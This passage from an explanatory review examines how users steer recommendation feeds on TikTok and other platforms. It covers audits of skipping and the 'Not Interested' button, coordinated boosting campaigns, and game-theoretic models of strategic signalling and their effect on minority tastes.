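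A skip meant watching a video for 0.2 to 2 seconds. The researchers did 15 runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. They chose cooking as a fairly harmless topic, and the other two because some videos about them can worsen body-image problems or encourage gambling.

The phases were short compared with real use, because 200 videos is about 60% of what the TikTok users in Masood and colleagues' study watched in an average day.

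An AI model used each video's description, hashtags and similar text to decide whether the video was on topic. In a test against human raters, the model found only 79% of the cooking videos, so the true share of cooking in the feed was probably higher than 44.5%. If the model made errors at the same rate in the feed as in the test, the true share was about 54%.

### Skipping compared with "Not Interested"

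Before the full set of runs, the researchers did a smaller follow-up test with copies of a cooking account. They assigned two accounts to each behaviour, so each result covers 400 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that tapped "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no recorded interest in cooking.

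Skipping therefore roughly halved the share of cooking videos compared with continuing to watch, but about one video in six was still about cooking. Someone who wanted none might reasonably conclude that skipping didn't work.

The accounts that tapped "Not Interested" did so after watching each cooking video, so they sent contradictory signals, and the tap seems to have outweighed the viewing. This is some evidence against the European Commission's claim that TikTok puts viewing time ahead of a user's request to see less of something, at least while the user keeps making the request. The button might work even better for someone who taps it immediately, but the audit didn't test that.

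The full set of runs gave less consistent results:

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of baseline account's feed | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Share after watching the topic | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Runs in which "Not Interested" beat skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic returned after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic returned after "Not Interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

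"Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten of the 15 runs, and skipping did about as well in the other five. In Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026), Kaplan advises people to use the button because it generally works better than swiping past videos. Swiping is faster, though, and an account that spends an average of 1.1 seconds on each video can skip 200 in less than four minutes.

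### When accounts started watching again

The last two rows of the table compare accounts with the same history. Kaplan and colleagues counted a topic as having returned if the account that started watching it again received significantly more of it than the account that kept signalling disinterest. The topic returned in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and 5 of 15 after "Not Interested".

Part of the difference may be because an account can only watch what the feed offers. If "Not Interested" has removed nearly all the cooking videos, the account has few chances to start watching them again. Skipping leaves more of them in the feed. This might also explain why betting videos returned less often than cooking videos, since betting videos are rare in an ordinary feed. But fitness videos were equally rare in the baseline feed, and they returned after skipping in four of five runs.

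In the audit, the accounts that stopped tapping the button also went back to watching the unwanted topic in full. Northeastern Global News leaves this out when it says that unwanted topics may reappear "within minutes" once a user stops tapping, which makes the result sound worse than it was. No account stopped tapping and skipped the videos, so the audit doesn't show that the button's effect wears off without renewed viewing.

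Whether the topic's return is a fault depends on the person. Someone who has started cooking again would want cooking videos to return. Someone trying to quit gambling who watches a few betting clips in a weak moment would leave the same kind of record, but would not want more betting clips.

### What software accounts cannot show about people

The audit shows how TikTok responds to certain behaviour, but not whether people can keep it up. The software skipped every video it was supposed to. A person who has decided to avoid betting clips may still watch one that looks exciting, and the third phase shows how much that could matter.

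The audit may in some ways underestimate how well people can steer their feeds. The accounts signalling disinterest either finished no videos or finished only the ones they were about to reject, so TikTok had no new interest to replace the old one. A person tired of cooking videos would probably watch something else, which could push cooking out of the feed faster. People can also like, share and follow, which these accounts did not do.

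However, the accounts had histories of only a few hundred videos, and a feed based on years of viewing may respond more slowly. The audit also can't show whether people would prefer the resulting feed, because test accounts have no preferences.

*PersonaAct* (2026) tried to simulate users more realistically. It used browsing records and interviews to train software to imitate particular people, then ran the software on the Chinese video services Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou. Recommendations became less varied with continued use, and the services differed in how readily their recommendations changed when the simulated user's behaviour did. The evaluation covered only two imitated people, far too few to show how results vary across a population.

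### Which actions change a feed most?

A 2022 audit of TikTok's website found that following a creator affected recommendations most, and that watching a video for longer had about the same effect as liking it. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated this and other early audits in January and February 2025 and found that watching had become the strongest signal, ahead of following (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025).

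The researchers ran pairs of accounts that behaved identically except for one action, such as watching some videos for longer, and compared hashtags to measure how much the two feeds diverged. In the watch-time tests, similarity between the feeds fell by one or two percentage points from the first 125 videos to the last 125. In the tests of likes and follows, similarity stayed about the same or rose.

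The ranking is shaky, partly because these differences are small. When the researchers requested the accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true for ordinary users who had used only the website, whereas actions in the phone app appeared as expected. Watching may have come first partly because TikTok didn't register most of the likes and follows. The ranking also depended on the measure. When Mosnar and colleagues counted videos with hashtags that matched an account's interests, liking eventually overtook watching.

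Another audit avoids this problem by varying only watch time. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) started from 1,000 videos on each of four political topics and followed the recommendations for 50 videos. In one condition, the software watched every video for 3 seconds. In the other, it watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant an AI model rated the title on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (highly relevant).

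The researchers added up relevance over each chain of videos. Dividing their totals by 50 gives a rough average per video:

| Topic | Three seconds on everything | Longer on relevant videos |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| China in general | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| South China Sea dispute | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Watch time alone was therefore enough to steer the feed, even for visitors who had not logged in and had no history. But even in the best case, the average score was only 0.32 out of 2, so most videos still had little to do with the topic. Dagtas and colleagues describe the effect as a rapid narrowing of content, which seems too strong. The effect was much weaker for the two specific conflicts than for the two broad subjects, so lingering may do little for someone with a narrow interest.

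### When a popular topic takes over

A person usually has several interests, and signals about one can crowd out another. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 accounts that used TikTok's website for about an hour a day over nine or 15 days. Each account simulated an interest in cooking and in one of four disputed topics: vaccines, climate change, the flat-earth theory or US politics. The software used an AI model to choose which videos to watch, liked and bookmarked each of those, and skipped the rest after one or two seconds.

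One group of 32 accounts began by watching 25 videos about cooking and 25 about their disputed topic. Cooking soon dominated their feeds. After three days, the researchers had these accounts search for and watch another 25 videos on the disputed topic, but this had almost no effect.

A second group of 32 accounts, eight for each topic, started with only the disputed topic but still watched cooking videos when they appeared. Over 15 days, the number of recommended videos about the disputed topic varied enormously:

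| Disputed topic | Videos received by eight accounts in 15 days |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

The accounts behaved the same way throughout, so deliberate watching works far better for some topics than for others. Popularity alone probably doesn't explain the gap between politics and vaccines, because Pecher and colleagues found that the leading hashtags for both were used on a similar scale. TikTok may treat topics associated with misinformation differently, or it may have had fewer suitable videos to recommend.

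An account that started with vaccine videos lost them while watching cooking videos that it also liked. A strategic user in this position might have to skip cooking videos to keep vaccine videos in their feed, just as the person in the earlier example skipped a cat video they would have enjoyed. No account in the audit tried this, so the audit can't show whether it would work.

It also can't separate the effects of watching, liking and bookmarking, because the accounts always did all three together on a video. Watching may have caused much of the effect, since the same research group had found that likes on the website often weren't recorded.

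### Boosting an item for other people

All these audits measure how an account's behaviour affects its own feed. In Fedorova and colleagues' survey, 57 of 100 people believed that their behaviour affected other people's recommendations too. One respondent had liked, shared, saved and commented on a woman's fundraising video to get it onto more people's feeds.

One person is unlikely to achieve much by watching and skipping on purpose. Groups may do better, and TikTok users have organised campaigns to promote creators whose work they think the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova and colleagues model such a campaign as a game to work out when it would succeed.

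The game starts with a table of how much each user likes each item. Most users like popular items, while a minority like only niche ones. The platform can't learn the whole table, so it summarises it as a set of patterns, such as "these people like these videos". Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value. The platform keeps patterns stronger than a limit, α, and discards the rest. If the niche patterns fall below α, the platform recommends popular items to everyone, including people who don't like them.

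A group of mainstream users now gives one niche item a rating of η, although they have no interest in it. "Rating" here covers any behaviour that the platform interprets as interest, including watch time. The niche item must be one that its fans like exclusively. The campaign is certain to work if it meets two conditions. The first is that η must be lower than the rating that any mainstream user gives their own favourite, or some of them might start receiving the niche item themselves. The second is

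α² < min(s², η²c + m) − η × √n × A

- s is the strength of the weakest mainstream pattern.
- c is the number of people in the group.
- m is the sum of the squared ratings from the niche item's real fans.
- n is the number of popular items.
- A is the highest total rating that the group's members give to any one popular item.

Take a made-up platform with four popular videos, each with 100 fans, and one niche video with nine. Everyone rates their favourite 1 and everything else 0. Each popular video's pattern has a strength of √100 = 10, and the niche video's has a strength of √9 = 3. If α is 5, the platform ignores the niche video and its nine fans get popular ones. Now suppose that some mainstream users, drawn equally from the four groups of fans, give the niche video a rating of 0.8:

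| Mainstream users who boost the video | Strength guaranteed by the formula | Actual strength of the weakest pattern | Do the niche fans get their video? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | No |
| 20 | 3.7 | 4.6 | No |
| 40 | 4.3 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 80 | 5.3 | 6.5 | Yes |

The formula gives a sufficient condition for success, so a campaign that doesn't meet it may still work. For example, the formula guarantees success with 80 boosters, but 40 are enough.

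A campaign also has a better chance if its members have varied tastes. If all 80 are fans of the same popular video, the strength of the weakest pattern is only 3.6 and the campaign fails. The platform mostly treats the niche video as something that fans of the popular video also like, and keeps recommending the popular one to the niche fans.

A successful campaign improves recommendations for the niche fans and makes them worse for nobody. The platform can gain too, even if the campaign is a protest against it. In the example with 80 boosters, the total of all ratings rises about 16%, from 409 to 473, which looks like more engagement.

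Fedorova and colleagues measure users' welfare by how much they like what the platform recommends, without subtracting the effort of taking part in the campaign. This omission makes little difference if the signal is a like, but if it is watch time, the 80 boosters have to sit through a video that doesn't interest them or leave it playing unattended.

### A test with book recommendations

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a website where people record and review the books they read. They trained an AI model on the records of about 85,000 users to pick, from a set of four books, the two that a user had actually added to their shelf.

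The original model usually chose popular books, even for people who preferred something else. The researchers picked ten less popular authors and altered the training data to simulate a campaign. They selected 80% of the users whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books. In the altered data, each of these users shelved a new book by one of the ten authors and had activity on older books by one or more of them.

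They tested the models on 149 cases in which a person had shelved one of the promoted books and the alternatives were by popular authors. The original model recommended the promoted book in 47 cases, or 32%, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. After the smallest campaign, the model recommended it in 145 cases, or 97%. Extra activity on more of the authors' older books brought no further improvement. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

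This is a large improvement, but 80% is far more participation than any real campaign could expect. Fedorova and colleagues think a smaller share would also work, but they didn't test one because retraining the models was expensive. The small loss of accuracy is also less reassuring than it seems, because the promoted books would rarely have been among the four options for people who didn't want them, so the model had few chances to recommend them to those people.

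### Placing one song in many playlists

A much smaller group can succeed if it knows where to act. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who each add the same new song to a playlist they own. The researchers took a model that the music service Deezer had used to suggest songs for playlists, and trained it on a public dataset of a million Spotify playlists.

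The model learns which songs tend to follow which others. Thousands of different songs may follow a hit, so adding one more makes no difference. But a rare song might appear in only a few playlists, so a fan who inserts the new song directly after it can create one of the strongest patterns the model has for what comes next. The service recommends only the songs at the top of its ranking, so a song that just misses the cutoff is not recommended at all.

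Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure success by

amplification = share of other playlists that get the song as a recommendation / share of playlists that the group changed

| Share of playlists changed | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Other playlists that get the song, after the rarest song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
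| 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

About 200 fans out of a million users achieved nothing by inserting a song into their playlists at random, but by coordinating they could get it recommended for nearly one in 200 other playlists. For larger groups, it worked better to place the song just before the most popular songs in the members' playlists. Putting it in the same position in every playlist was almost useless.

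Fans using the first tactic need to know which songs are rare across the whole service, but they can't see its training data. Public stream counts for each song were a good substitute. With these counts, a group that controlled 1% of playlists got more than 85% of the effect it would have had with complete information, and a group that controlled 0.1% got about half.

The campaign did little damage to other people's recommendations, and the losses were spread across artists of varying popularity. But the model had no defences against coordination, and the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A real service could look for a new song that suddenly appears after hundreds of unrelated rare ones.

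This simulation and the Goodreads test show that coordinated behaviour can change what a model recommends to strangers. Neither involved dwell time, and they don't show that a group could do the same on a live platform by lingering on a video.

### Fake listeners and minimum listening times

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that someone who controls many playlists could use the same tactics for private gain, and that popular artists could use them to become even more dominant. Researchers had already studied "shilling attacks", in which an attacker creates fake users to promote an item. Unlike the fans, fake users have no listening experience to protect, so the attacker can fill their records with whatever best promotes the item.

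Streaming fraud uses fake listening to collect royalties, and a minimum listening time can make it more efficient. Suppose a service pays $0.004 (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's illustrative rate) for every play that lasts at least 30 seconds. An account that plays three-minute songs to the end, day and night, generates 480 plays and $1.92 a day. If software skips to the next song after 30 seconds, the account generates 2,880 plays and $11.52 a day. A thousand such accounts would bring in more than $11,000 a day if nobody noticed.

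The cutoff is meant to exclude people who skip a song almost immediately, but a fraudster can use it to work out exactly how long to listen. Raising it to 60 seconds would halve the income from each of the fraudster's accounts, but it would also exclude more real listeners. Many plays ending just after the cutoff would be an obvious warning sign, so a careful fraudster would vary the times and earn less.

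If the service also trains its recommender system on these plays, they distort recommendations as well as royalties. Thirty seconds of listening by software would count as interest in the song, and the system might then recommend it to real people with similar listening histories.

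## What happens to people with minority tastes when users signal on purpose?

Suppose someone likes chess videos most but also enjoys comedy, as nearly everyone does. If they watch comedy, a recommender system may mistake them for a typical user and send them football. Haupt and colleagues, who found in a survey that many TikTok users curate their feeds, also modelled this problem mathematically. In their model, people with minority tastes can gain by skipping popular videos they like, though this result holds under narrower conditions than the paper suggests.

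### The model

The model is a game with three stages:

1. The system commits to a policy, a rule for what it will recommend after each possible viewing record. Users know the rule.
2. During the cold start, the system shows everyone a random mix of content. Users decide how much of each type to watch.
3. The system applies its rule to each person's record and recommends one type of content from then on.

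The model gives the system and the user identical payoffs. It includes no advertising revenue and no impulses that users later regret, so any harm in it comes from users having to communicate their tastes through viewing.

Watching a video the user likes is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0. The expected payoff is

payoff = Σ p × (2 × min(θ, a) − a) + W × θ(recommended type)

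The sum covers the types of content shown in the cold start. For each type, p is how often the user gets a chance to watch it, θ is the share of its videos they like, and a is the share they watch. W is how much the later recommendations matter compared with the cold start. The first part is highest when a equals θ, so a naive user watches exactly what they like. The model includes only whether someone watched a video, so dwell time is reduced to a choice between watching and skipping.

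Haupt and colleagues compare two kinds of system. The first assumes that what users consume reflects what they like, so if a group never watches comedy, the system infers that the group dislikes comedy. It then chooses the best rule for these apparent tastes, and users choose their best response to that rule. The outcome is an equilibrium if their behaviour produces the same apparent tastes that the system started from.

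The other system accounts for signalling. It uses the true share of users with each set of tastes, and it chooses its rule after predicting how users will respond. On average, its users do at least as well as the face-value system's users, because it could always adopt that system's rule and get the same behaviour. But people's true tastes are hard to learn when most of the available records already contain deliberate signals.

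### Why a chess fan skips comedy

Haupt and colleagues' main example has a majority group, a minority group and three types of content. Here the majority are football fans, the minority are chess fans, and comedy is the mainstream content. In the original, both groups like nearly all mainstream content. Rounding that up to all of it makes the arithmetic easier:

| Share of videos liked | Football | Comedy | Chess |
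|---|---|---|---|
| Football fans (55% of users) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chess fans (45% of users) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

During the cold start, each person has an average of one chance to watch something, split equally between the three types. The number of comedy videos that a willing viewer watches follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events, with a mean of 1/3. The chance that they watch none is e^(−1/3), or about 72%. Later recommendations matter twice as much as the cold start, so W is 2.

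Now suppose all chess fans skip comedy. A system that treats skipping as dislike infers that only football fans like comedy. Its best rule is then to recommend chess to anyone who has watched a chess video or nothing at all, and football to everyone else.

Someone with a blank record is 53% likely to be a chess fan, given the sizes of the groups. Chess fans watch only one type of content, so they have a 72% chance of watching nothing, compared with 51% for football fans, who watch two types. The rule also involves a tie, since football fans would be just as happy with comedy. The example assumes that the system sends them football, which they like slightly more in the original.

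A chess fan who follows the others and skips comedy gets 1/3 from chess videos in the cold start. They are then certain to get chess:

skip comedy: 1/3 + 2 × 1 = 2.33

A chess fan who watches comedy gets 2/3 in the cold start. But if they happen to watch some comedy and no chess, the system will take them for a football fan. The chance of this is 0.283 × 0.717, or about 20%:

watch comedy: 2/3 + 2 × (1 − 0.203) = 2.26

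Skipping is slightly better for the chess fans, because they lose 0.33 at first but avoid an expected loss of 0.41 later. The behaviour also sustains itself, because their skipping makes comedy look like something only football fans watch.

The rule treats people who watch both comedy and chess as chess fans, which is a generous assumption. The system has no evidence about such people, because nobody in this equilibrium watches both. If the rule treated them as football fans instead, watching comedy would be worth only 2.10.

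These figures correct some slips in the 2023 paper. The minority's size, as printed, works out to more than half of all users, and the calculation of the minority's payoffs uses viewing rates three times too high. Haupt and colleagues do not seem to have published a revised version. The incentive to skip remains after these corrections. The paper also concludes that minority users will watch minority content they don't like, but that doesn't follow from this example, because a chess fan who skips comedy is already certain to get chess.

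Football fans do worse than chess fans here. About half of them watch nothing during the cold start and get chess, which they dislike, so their expected payoff is only 1.64. In the abstract of a 2023 talk on the model, Haupt and colleagues say minority users are at an "unfair disadvantage" because they can't watch mainstream content without losing their own. Chess fans do give up something that football fans can enjoy freely, but they still end up better off in this example.

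### How skipping hurts other chess fans

If all chess fans watched the comedy they liked, the system would learn that both groups enjoy it. It could then recommend comedy to anyone it was unsure about, and nobody would get videos they disliked. The payoff to one chess fan therefore depends on what the others do:

| | This person skips comedy | This person watches comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Other chess fans skip comedy | 2.33 | 2.26 |
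| Other chess fans watch comedy | 2.33 | 2.67 |

If only one chess fan starts watching comedy, that fan loses a little. If all chess fans did and the system learned from it, each would gain 0.33. None of them would then have a reason to go back to skipping comedy, so honest viewing is also an equilibrium. The same users and the same kind of system can end up in either equilibrium, skipping or honest viewing.

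Haupt and colleagues state a more general theorem for two groups: if members of a group are distorting their viewing, each would be at least as well off if the others in the group stopped. They reason that distorted viewing makes the whole group's tastes look more extreme than they are, and the system then serves the group according to those exaggerated tastes.

The theorem holds in the chess example but not in every case with two groups, because skipping can also make a group easier to recognise. Suppose both groups like only 45% of comedy videos. Football fans then have a reason to watch every comedy video they are shown, even ones they dislike, to avoid being sent chess. Chess fans still get 2.33 each if they all skip comedy. If all chess fans watched the comedy they liked while football fans carried on as before, a blank record would no longer indicate a chess fan, so the system would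 recommend comedy to people with blank records and each chess fan would get only about 1.70.

### Is personalisation worth having?

In the original example, a system that ignored the cold start and recommended comedy to everyone would give each person a payoff of 2.67, the highest possible. Both groups do worse with personalisation and skipping, which give chess fans 2.33 and football fans 1.64.

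Everyone would like a comedy-only feed, but the system's records would make it look worse than the personalised feed. Because chess fans never watch comedy, the comedy-only feed would appear to suit only the football fans, who are 55% of users. The personalised feed suits 72% of users, made up of all the chess fans and the nearly half of football fans whom the system recognises.

This comparison depends on comedy being extremely popular. If chess fans liked fewer than about 86% of comedy videos, they would do better with the personalised system, even though they would have to skip comedy to benefit from it. The example shows that signalling can make personalisation worse than no personalisation, but few real feeds could replace everything with one type of content that almost everybody likes.

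### What the result depends on

Several features of the example make skipping worthwhile, and some of them are unrealistic.

Haupt and colleagues assume that users know the system's rule exactly, but acknowledge that users of real platforms have only folk theories. A chess fan who believed that watching comedy would bring football, when the system treated comedy as neutral, would get 2.33 instead of 2.67. They might never notice the mistake, because their feed would be full of chess, as they had intended.

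There are only two groups, and everyone in a group behaves the same way. In the rounded example, even a few chess fans who watched comedy would break the pattern. Someone who had watched only comedy might then belong to either group, so comedy would be a safer recommendation for them than football. Other chess fans could then watch comedy without risk. If football fans liked football much more than comedy, it would take more of these honest viewers to break the pattern.

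In the model, the cold start is separate from the rest of the game, so a mistake at the end of it is permanent. On a real platform, a chess fan who gets football can skip it, and the system can learn from that. Being able to correct mistakes corresponds to a smaller W, and skipping comedy is worthwhile only if W is more than about 1.6.

The example's cold start is also extremely short. If people had five chances to watch something instead of one, and the later recommendations were worth five times as much, a chess fan would have an 81% chance of watching at least one chess video, which is decisive under the rule. Watching comedy would then be slightly better than skipping it. TikTok users see hundreds of videos a day, so the incentive to skip comedy could disappear within minutes if the system gave a clear interest in chess as much weight as the rule does. The incentive could last longer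 if the system gave more weight to the comedy.

### Smaller minorities

The chess fans in the example have to make up between 42% and 50% of users. If they made up less than 42%, a blank record would more likely belong to a football fan, so the system would do best to recommend football, and a chess fan would gain nothing by skipping comedy.

A small minority has a different reason to signal. Suppose chess fans are 10% of users and like 80% of chess videos, while chess fans and the majority both like half of comedy videos. The system will recommend football to anyone who hasn't watched chess. By watching every chess video they are shown, including the ones they dislike, a chess fan loses 0.067 in the cold start and gains 0.079 later. This is the exaggerated behaviour that Haupt and colleagues described, and it matches what the respondents said about engaging with videos they don't love to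 see more of the same type.

However, the gain is tiny. Each chess fan gets about 0.82, compared with 2.5 for a football fan. Most of the gap exists because the system doesn't recognise 72% of the chess fans, even when they signal as well as they can.

*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies this problem without modelling signalling directly. The model again has two groups, and the system is meant to give each person what they want, but it has only noisy signals of their tastes. If the noise is symmetric, meaning that each group's signals mirror the other's, the minority's content never gets a larger share of recommendations than the minority's share of the population.

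The effect can be large. Suppose the two groups' true tastes are one unit apart on a scale, the system's measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a unit, and the minority is 10% of users. The best policy then gives 98% of the majority what they want, but only 46% of the minority, and minority content makes up about 6% of recommendations. The system favors the majority when a signal is ambiguous because such signals more often come from the larger group, not because it is biased against anyone.

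Asymmetric noise can reverse this. Suppose that 10 out of 100 people like chess and the other 90 like football. All 10 chess fans and 10 of the football fans send the same signal, while the other 80 football fans send a different one. The first signal is equally likely to come from either group, so recommending chess to all 20 people who send it is as good as any other choice. Every chess fan then gets chess, but only 89% of football fans get football. Haupt shows that an optimal policy can recommend minority content to at most twice the minority's share of the population, which is 20% here.

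*The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences* (Haupt, 2025) suggests that users' own efforts may create such an asymmetry. In the main example, chess fans who skip comedy become easy to recognise, and all the system's mistakes affect football fans. Deliberate signalling can therefore help a minority that the system would otherwise overlook, although its members have to give up videos they like or sit through ones they don't.

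In the model by Fedorova and colleagues, mainstream users can help such a minority by boosting niche items, whereas in Haupt and colleagues' model the minority has to do the signalling itself.

### Is there evidence that this happens?

No study seems to have directly tested whether people with unusual tastes skip popular videos more often to protect their feeds. The closest evidence is that nine respondents to the TikTok survey avoided some videos to keep them from clogging their feeds, but the survey didn't establish whether these respondents had unusual tastes or whether the videos were popular.

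In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, cooking videos crowded out vaccine videos, which supports the model's premise that a popular interest can hide a less popular one. Real users with both interests may therefore have a reason to skip cooking videos, but the audit used software accounts, so it doesn't show whether any of them do.

Interviews and surveys of minority groups have found related problems. *We're not all construction workers* (2024) examines how TikTok's feed creates spaces for Latin American identity in the United States while also compressing that identity. People who exaggerate their tastes to be recognised would probably get a narrow feed like this, but a system can also produce one without any signalling.

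*The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) demonstrates this with simulated users. Each minority user liked a minority topic and one majority topic equally. The system represented every user and every item as a single point in space and recommended the items closest to the user. The minority topic ended up far from all the others, so a minority user's point couldn't be close to both of their interests. More than 99% of the items recommended to minority users came from the minority topic, when about 45% should have.

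These simulated users were honest, yet their feeds would look much like those of the chess fans who skip comedy. In Haupt and colleagues' model, chess fans would get comedy if they all started watching it. The simulated users already like majority content and still don't get it, so a platform would have to change how it represents people with more than one interest.

A feed may also lack minority content because hardly anyone makes it. One respondent to the TikTok survey saw a wide range of LGBT people in the app but very rarely anyone of their own age who was as feminine as they were, and had begun to suspect that TikTok had no such creators. If so, the respondent could not get such videos by deliberately watching or skipping others.

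## What does a system learn wrongly when its users anticipate it?

Suppose a person likes half of the videos an app shows them. They skip 20% of the ones they like, perhaps because they are in the wrong mood, and 80% of the ones they don't. Out of 100 videos, they skip 10 that they like and 40 that they don't, so there is a 20% chance that they liked any given video they skipped. A system that knows these rates can get the same answer from Bayes' rule:

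P(liked | skip) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20

The person then starts managing their feed and deliberately skips half of the liked videos they would have watched. They now skip 30 videos they like and, as before, 40 that they don't. The true chance that they liked a skipped video is 30/70, or 43%, but a system that relies on the old rates still infers 20%. Watching also becomes less informative, because the chance that they liked a video they watched falls from 80% to 67%.

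The system could detect that the skip rate has risen from 50% to 70%. But if its designers assume that people still skip 20% of the videos they like and 80% of those they dislike, it can only attribute the rise to this person liking fewer videos. Solving 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.7 gives p = 1/6. The new data would make the system's estimate worse, because it would put the share of videos the person likes at only 17% and the chance that they liked a skipped video at under 5%.

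How much this error matters depends on how the platform uses the estimate. If someone skips cat videos to see fewer of them, a system that treats skips as signs of dislike gives them what they want. The error does more harm when the platform uses the same records to answer a different question.

### A game between a viewer and a platform

The repeated game that Cen and colleagues published in 2023, before their music-player experiment, shows when deliberate signals help a platform and when they mislead it. The platform starts with a fixed set of user models, each of which gives the probability of every possible reaction to every item. It also assigns each model a probability of being the right one for this user, and updates it after every reaction:

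new probability of a model ∝ old probability × P(reaction | item, model)

The algorithm is a rule that turns these probabilities into recommendations. The user knows the rule and the models, and reacts in whatever way serves them best in the long run, after allowing for the effort of not reacting naturally. Because only the long run counts, the platform can't discourage signalling by waiting a few weeks before using new data.

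Over time, the platform usually settles on whichever model best fits the user's behaviour, even if none fits well. If no model describes the user correctly, the user can therefore influence which wrong model the platform settles on.

The paper's example is a film service that offers horror films and comedies. The service models three types of user: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on anything. It recommends films in proportion to their estimated probability of being clicked. It also recommends a few at random, which are excluded from the figures below.

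Suppose a service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and in its models people click on 80% of the films in a category they like. One person likes eight of the horror films and five of the comedies. If they click on everything they like, their first click on a comedy rules out the model of a horror fan, which gives that click zero probability. The service then classifies them as someone who clicks on anything and fills half their feed with comedies, and they click on 65% of its recommendations. If they ignore every comedy, the service classifies them as a horror fan and recommends only horror films, and they click on 80% of them.

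The platform's payoff in this example depends only on clicks, so it gains too. Cen and colleagues prove that users' strategic behaviour never leaves a platform worse off if the platform keeps its algorithm and user models fixed and has the same payoff as the user. The same holds if the platform's payoff is the amount of engagement, and the user's payoff is that amount for items they like and minus that amount for items they don't.

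These conditions leave out some important cases. Someone trying to break a habit may skip the videos that would hold them longest, which is good for them but reduces engagement. A platform that earns money from their attention would prefer that they watch without anticipating how the recommender will respond.

### Records from one algorithm can mislead about another

Suppose the film service wants to recommend fewer toxic films and plans to cut the weight it gives each of them by 90%. The toxic films happen to be the eight horror films this person likes and the five comedies they dislike.

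The person's record contains clicks on eight horror films and nothing else. An analyst who works from this record will predict that the change cuts clicks from 80% of recommendations to 29%, because those films would make up only 0.8 / (0.8 + 2) of a horror fan's feed.

In fact, the person would start clicking on comedies and ignoring horror. Once the service relearned their tastes from this behaviour, the five comedies they like would make up 5 / (5 + 0.5) of their feed, and clicks would rise to 91%. The analyst would have rejected a change that was good for everyone, because the person had hidden their interest in comedy from the old algorithm.

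More detailed user models don't remove this risk. Cen and colleagues show that even if a platform's models can describe almost any behaviour, its forecast will be badly wrong for some tiny change to the algorithm and some set of user preferences. If the variance of the platform's payoff is about the same however the user behaves, the error can be close to the maximum possible. If users are naive, sufficiently detailed models can make the forecast as accurate as the platform likes, provided that small changes in its estimates lead only to small changes in its recommendations.

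This existence result shows that a platform can't rule out such errors, but it doesn't show that they are common. The proof also assumes that users know exactly how the algorithm works and adapt to the smallest change. Cen and colleagues expect imperfect knowledge to make the problem worse, which seems right for users who act on false rumours. But many people would never notice a tiny change, so a forecast based on their old behaviour might stay accurate for months.

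### A better user model can lower the platform's payoff

Adding user models can harm a platform when users are strategic, though normally it helps or at worst makes no difference. For example, say the service now has a larger catalogue, with 10 horror films and 160 comedies. In its three original models, people click on 60% of the films in a category they like. One person likes eight of the horror films and eight of the comedies.

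The service adds a fourth model of people who click on 80% of horror films and 5% of comedies, which describes this person perfectly. But the service still recommends films in proportion to predicted clicks, and there are so many comedies that they would take up half the feed.

| Share of recommendations the person clicks on | Naive user | Strategic user |
|---|---|---|
| Three user models | 9% | 80% |
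| Four user models | 42.5% | 70% |

The fourth model is a great improvement for a naive user. The strategic user had been getting an all-horror feed by ignoring comedies. The same behaviour now fits the fourth model better than the horror model, so it would fill their feed with comedies. To be classed as a horror fan again, they must click on no more than about 70% of horror films, which means also skipping one they like.

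According to Cen and colleagues, the general result is that a platform that describes users better can accidentally take away their means of signalling and push them into more extreme behaviour. Like the result about forecasts, it shows only that this can happen. The outcome in the example is due as much to the recommendation rule as to the new model. If the service recommended the films with the highest predicted click rates, it would show this person nothing but horror, and they would have no reason to hide anything.

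### What more engagement means in a platform test

Companies often choose between algorithms by running both for a week or so and comparing engagement. If users work harder to correct a worse feed, the worse algorithm can get more engagement and be chosen.

Suppose a person wants 60 of every 100 videos the old algorithm shows them. They watch those for 20 seconds on average and the others for 5, and they press "like" on six. With the new algorithm, they want only 50 of every 100. Annoyed, they watch the ones they want for 30 seconds to encourage more of the same, swipe the rest away after 2 seconds, and press "like" on ten.

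| Per 100 videos | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Videos the person wants | 60 | 50 |
| Seconds watched | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Likes | 6 | 10 |

Watch time is up 14% and likes are up by two-thirds, although the feed is worse. A short test is especially likely to capture the period when a person is trying to correct the feed, because they can stop making the effort once they succeed and may give up if they fail.

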